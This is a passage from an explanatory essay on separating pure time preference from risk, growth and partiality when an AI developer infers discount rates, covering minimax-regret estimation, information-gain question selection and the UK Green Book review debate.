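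For those cases, *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) recommends the option whose largest possible loss is smallest. Suppose the programme costs 200. Funding it loses 118 if the patient account is true, and rejecting it forgoes 168 if the impatient account is true. Under this rule, the developer should fund it. If partial funding is possible, funding 59% of the programme limits the loss to about 69 on either account.

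When the task is to estimate a quantity, the rule picks the middle of the range. The corrected weight at 100 years lies between 0.08 and 0.37, so the rule's estimate is 0.225, which can be wrong by at most 0.143. This corresponds to a rate of about 1.5%. Averaging the rates at the two ends of the range would give 1.75% and a weight of 0.17, which could be wrong by 0.19.

Lazzati and Metelli illustrate the rule with a simulated person who has preferences about the objects on a road. Their algorithm estimated how much this person preferred always steering right to always steering left. Six pieces of feedback narrowed the answer to between −0.62 and 1.02. The midpoint, 0.20, could be wrong by at most 0.82, whereas an arbitrary reward from the feasible set could be wrong by up to 1.64. The true answer was 0.39. The range includes zero, so the feedback did not establish which direction the person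 preferred.

DeCanio, Manski and Sanstad (2022) applied similar reasoning to climate policy in *Minimax-Regret Climate Policy with Deep Uncertainty in Climate Modeling and Intergenerational Discounting*. They looked for the policy with the smallest maximum regret across several climate models and a range of discount rates. The range covered moral disagreement as well as uncertainty about facts, and their analysis pointed to a relatively low rate of 2%.

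The weakness of this approach is that the extremes of the range determine the answer. If the developer also includes an account in which all of the 3% is pure time preference, the corrected weight could be as high as 1, and the midpoint rises from 0.225 to 0.54. So the developer should justify the most extreme accounts especially carefully. Lazzati and Metelli use the worst case because they assume no probabilities for the candidate rewards. If good evidence makes the patient account 90% likely, the expected weight is 0.11, and a programme costing 200 is no longer worth funding.

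Freeman and Groom recommend against ranges in government appraisal. They would give each project a single rate based on its length and risk, and end the Green Book's practice of also testing long-term projects with ρ = 0. They think a present value should reflect the Treasury's single best view of social welfare, and that officials should publish undiscounted benefits separately so that people can debate fairness between generations. That makes sense for a Treasury, which can choose its own ρ, but a developer trying to infer someone else's ρ should report the uncertainty.

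### Choosing the next question

The developer could also ask the respondent another question that fixes risk, growth and closeness, such as a choice between giving £100 to someone now and £180 to someone in 50 years. Repeating a question that leaves all three open would be useless, because both accounts predict the same answer. The £180 is worth £66 on the impatient account and £140 on the patient one. With σ = £20, the softmax rule predicts an 84% chance that the respondent chooses the earlier payment on the impatient account and a 12% chance on the patient one.

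A standard way to compare questions is by information gain, the expected reduction in uncertainty from the answer. If both accounts are initially equally likely, this question has an information gain of about 0.42 bits, where one bit would identify the correct account. If the respondent chooses the earlier payment, the probability of the impatient account rises from 50% to 88%. Offering £1,000 in 50 years would provide almost no information, since respondents would nearly always take it under either account.

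Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, use this rule to teach robots. People showing a robot how to carry a cup of coffee may keep it away from a laptop but forget about a person nearby. The method identifies the features that the demonstrations neglected, discards what the robot seemed to learn about them, and keeps what it learned about the rest. It then chooses questions by information gain. In simulations, the robot performed 13% better on average after five questions than with the standard method, and the largest improvement in any setting was 30.8%.

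The robot can also tell people which feature to think about. In a study with 12 participants, this explanation and the better starting beliefs each improved learning, and using both helped more than expected from their separate effects. But the researchers gave the robot the correct list of neglected features, which a developer studying discounting would not have.

Directing attention also has a drawback. In the simulations where the demonstrations had neglected only one feature, the explanations helped at first, but performance then declined. The simulated person was judging only the neglected feature, so the answers gave no information about how it compared with the rest. One participant in the real study was also unsure how much priority to give that feature. Similarly, a survey that tells people to think only about whether the recipients will exist might measure their doubt well without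 showing how much that doubt matters compared with growth or partiality.

### The dispute over what to remove

People who agree on the size of each component can still disagree about which to keep. Descriptivists keep revealed time preference because they think a discount rate should reflect the preferences people reveal in markets and other choices. Prescriptivists think the rate should follow from ethical principles, and usually set pure time preference to zero, as CETEx did in its advice to the Treasury. Others, including Mogensen and Beard and Kaczmarek, defend some partiality towards people close to us. Keeping all the components from the first design gives an outcome in 100 years a weight of 0.05. Removing pure time preference raises this to 0.08, and removing partiality as well raises it to 0.14.

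The economist William Nordhaus is a leading descriptivist. Freeman and Groom explain that descriptivists take a market return, subtract the growth term and treat the remainder as pure time preference. Nordhaus compares the economist to a marine biologist who studies what sea creatures eat without judging whether it is fair. The comparison works for predicting what markets will do, but using the same number to decide what an AI system should recommend is a moral choice, since unborn people had no part in setting market prices.

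Freeman and Groom take a position in between, treating pure time preference as an ethical quantity that evidence can inform. They reject evidence from people's impatience with their own money, because even a perfect measurement would describe private choices over days or months, whereas governments act for society over generations. They would accept experiments in which people decide on society's behalf, which give much lower rates. Henderson and Bateman object that ignoring how people actually discount replaces evidence with a view about how they ought to. But anyone who relies on actual discounting still has to choose between the rate people apply to their own money and the lower rate they would apply for society.

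Freeman and Groom imagine two societies with the same population and the same wellbeing at every date. People die at 65 in one and at 70 in the other, and a newborn replaces each person who dies. A discount rate based on individual mortality would be higher in the first society, so its future wellbeing would count for less, even though both societies have the same amount. Freeman and Groom therefore exclude individual deaths from the social discount rate and count the lives a project saves among its benefits.

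Evidence could help more with the chance of extinction, because disagreement about it is about facts. An extinction risk of 1% a year implies a 63% chance that humanity will disappear within a century. The Stern Review, a 2006 report on climate economics, uses 0.1% a year, which implies about 9.5%.

Freeman and Groom recommended keeping the Green Book's 1% risk term but changing what it represents. The term had combined the risks of extinction, individual death and obsolescence in unspecified amounts. They would reinterpret it as compensation for the fact that most projects pay off best when the economy is already doing well. An analyst removing extinction risk would have to subtract an unknown part of the old 1%, but nothing from the new one. In November 2026 the government lowered the headline rate from 3.5% to 3%, and the University of York (2026) reported that ministers had accepted 15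 of the review's 23 recommendations in full.

| Dispute | Evidence that would help | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| How much of people's discounting is pure time preference? | Surveys that vary each condition independently and ask about beliefs | Whether to keep it |
| How likely is extinction? | Research on particular dangers | How far to trust a forecast that nobody can check in time |
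| Do people stand by their impatience? | Showing them what it implies and asking again | Whether standing by it makes it right |
| How much do people favour those close to them? | Comparing relatives and strangers at the same dates | Whether an AI system serving many people should share one person's ties |

No experiment can settle the judgements in the last column. Freeman and Groom warn officials against hiding such judgements in a technical formula and quote the economist Partha Dasgupta's remark that social ethics has "an irremediably democratic element". A developer who sets ρ to zero should say so and publish the results with and without the change.

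### How to judge a claim of successful separation

Someone who reads that a survey, algorithm or reward model has isolated pure time preference should check the following:

- **The size of the benefits.** The study should state them or measure them separately from the discount rate.
- **The assumed choice rule.** The result should survive a different plausible account of people's errors, or the study should report how much it changes.
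- **Independent variation.** A table of the conditions should show that risk, growth and closeness did not always change together, and should include a group with all of them fixed.
- **Beliefs.** Respondents should have said what they thought would happen, including whether they believed any guarantee.
- **A prediction that could have failed.** The researchers should have predicted the rate for a new combination of conditions before seeing the answers, with a margin of error small enough to detect an interaction.
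- **Another way of asking.** A second question format should give similar components, and not just a similar total.
- **The effect on the decision.** The study should report every decomposition that fits, and say whether they lead to different choices at the relevant time horizon.
- **The reason for the removal.** A good measurement of ρ does not justify deleting it, so the developer should give a separate argument for doing so.
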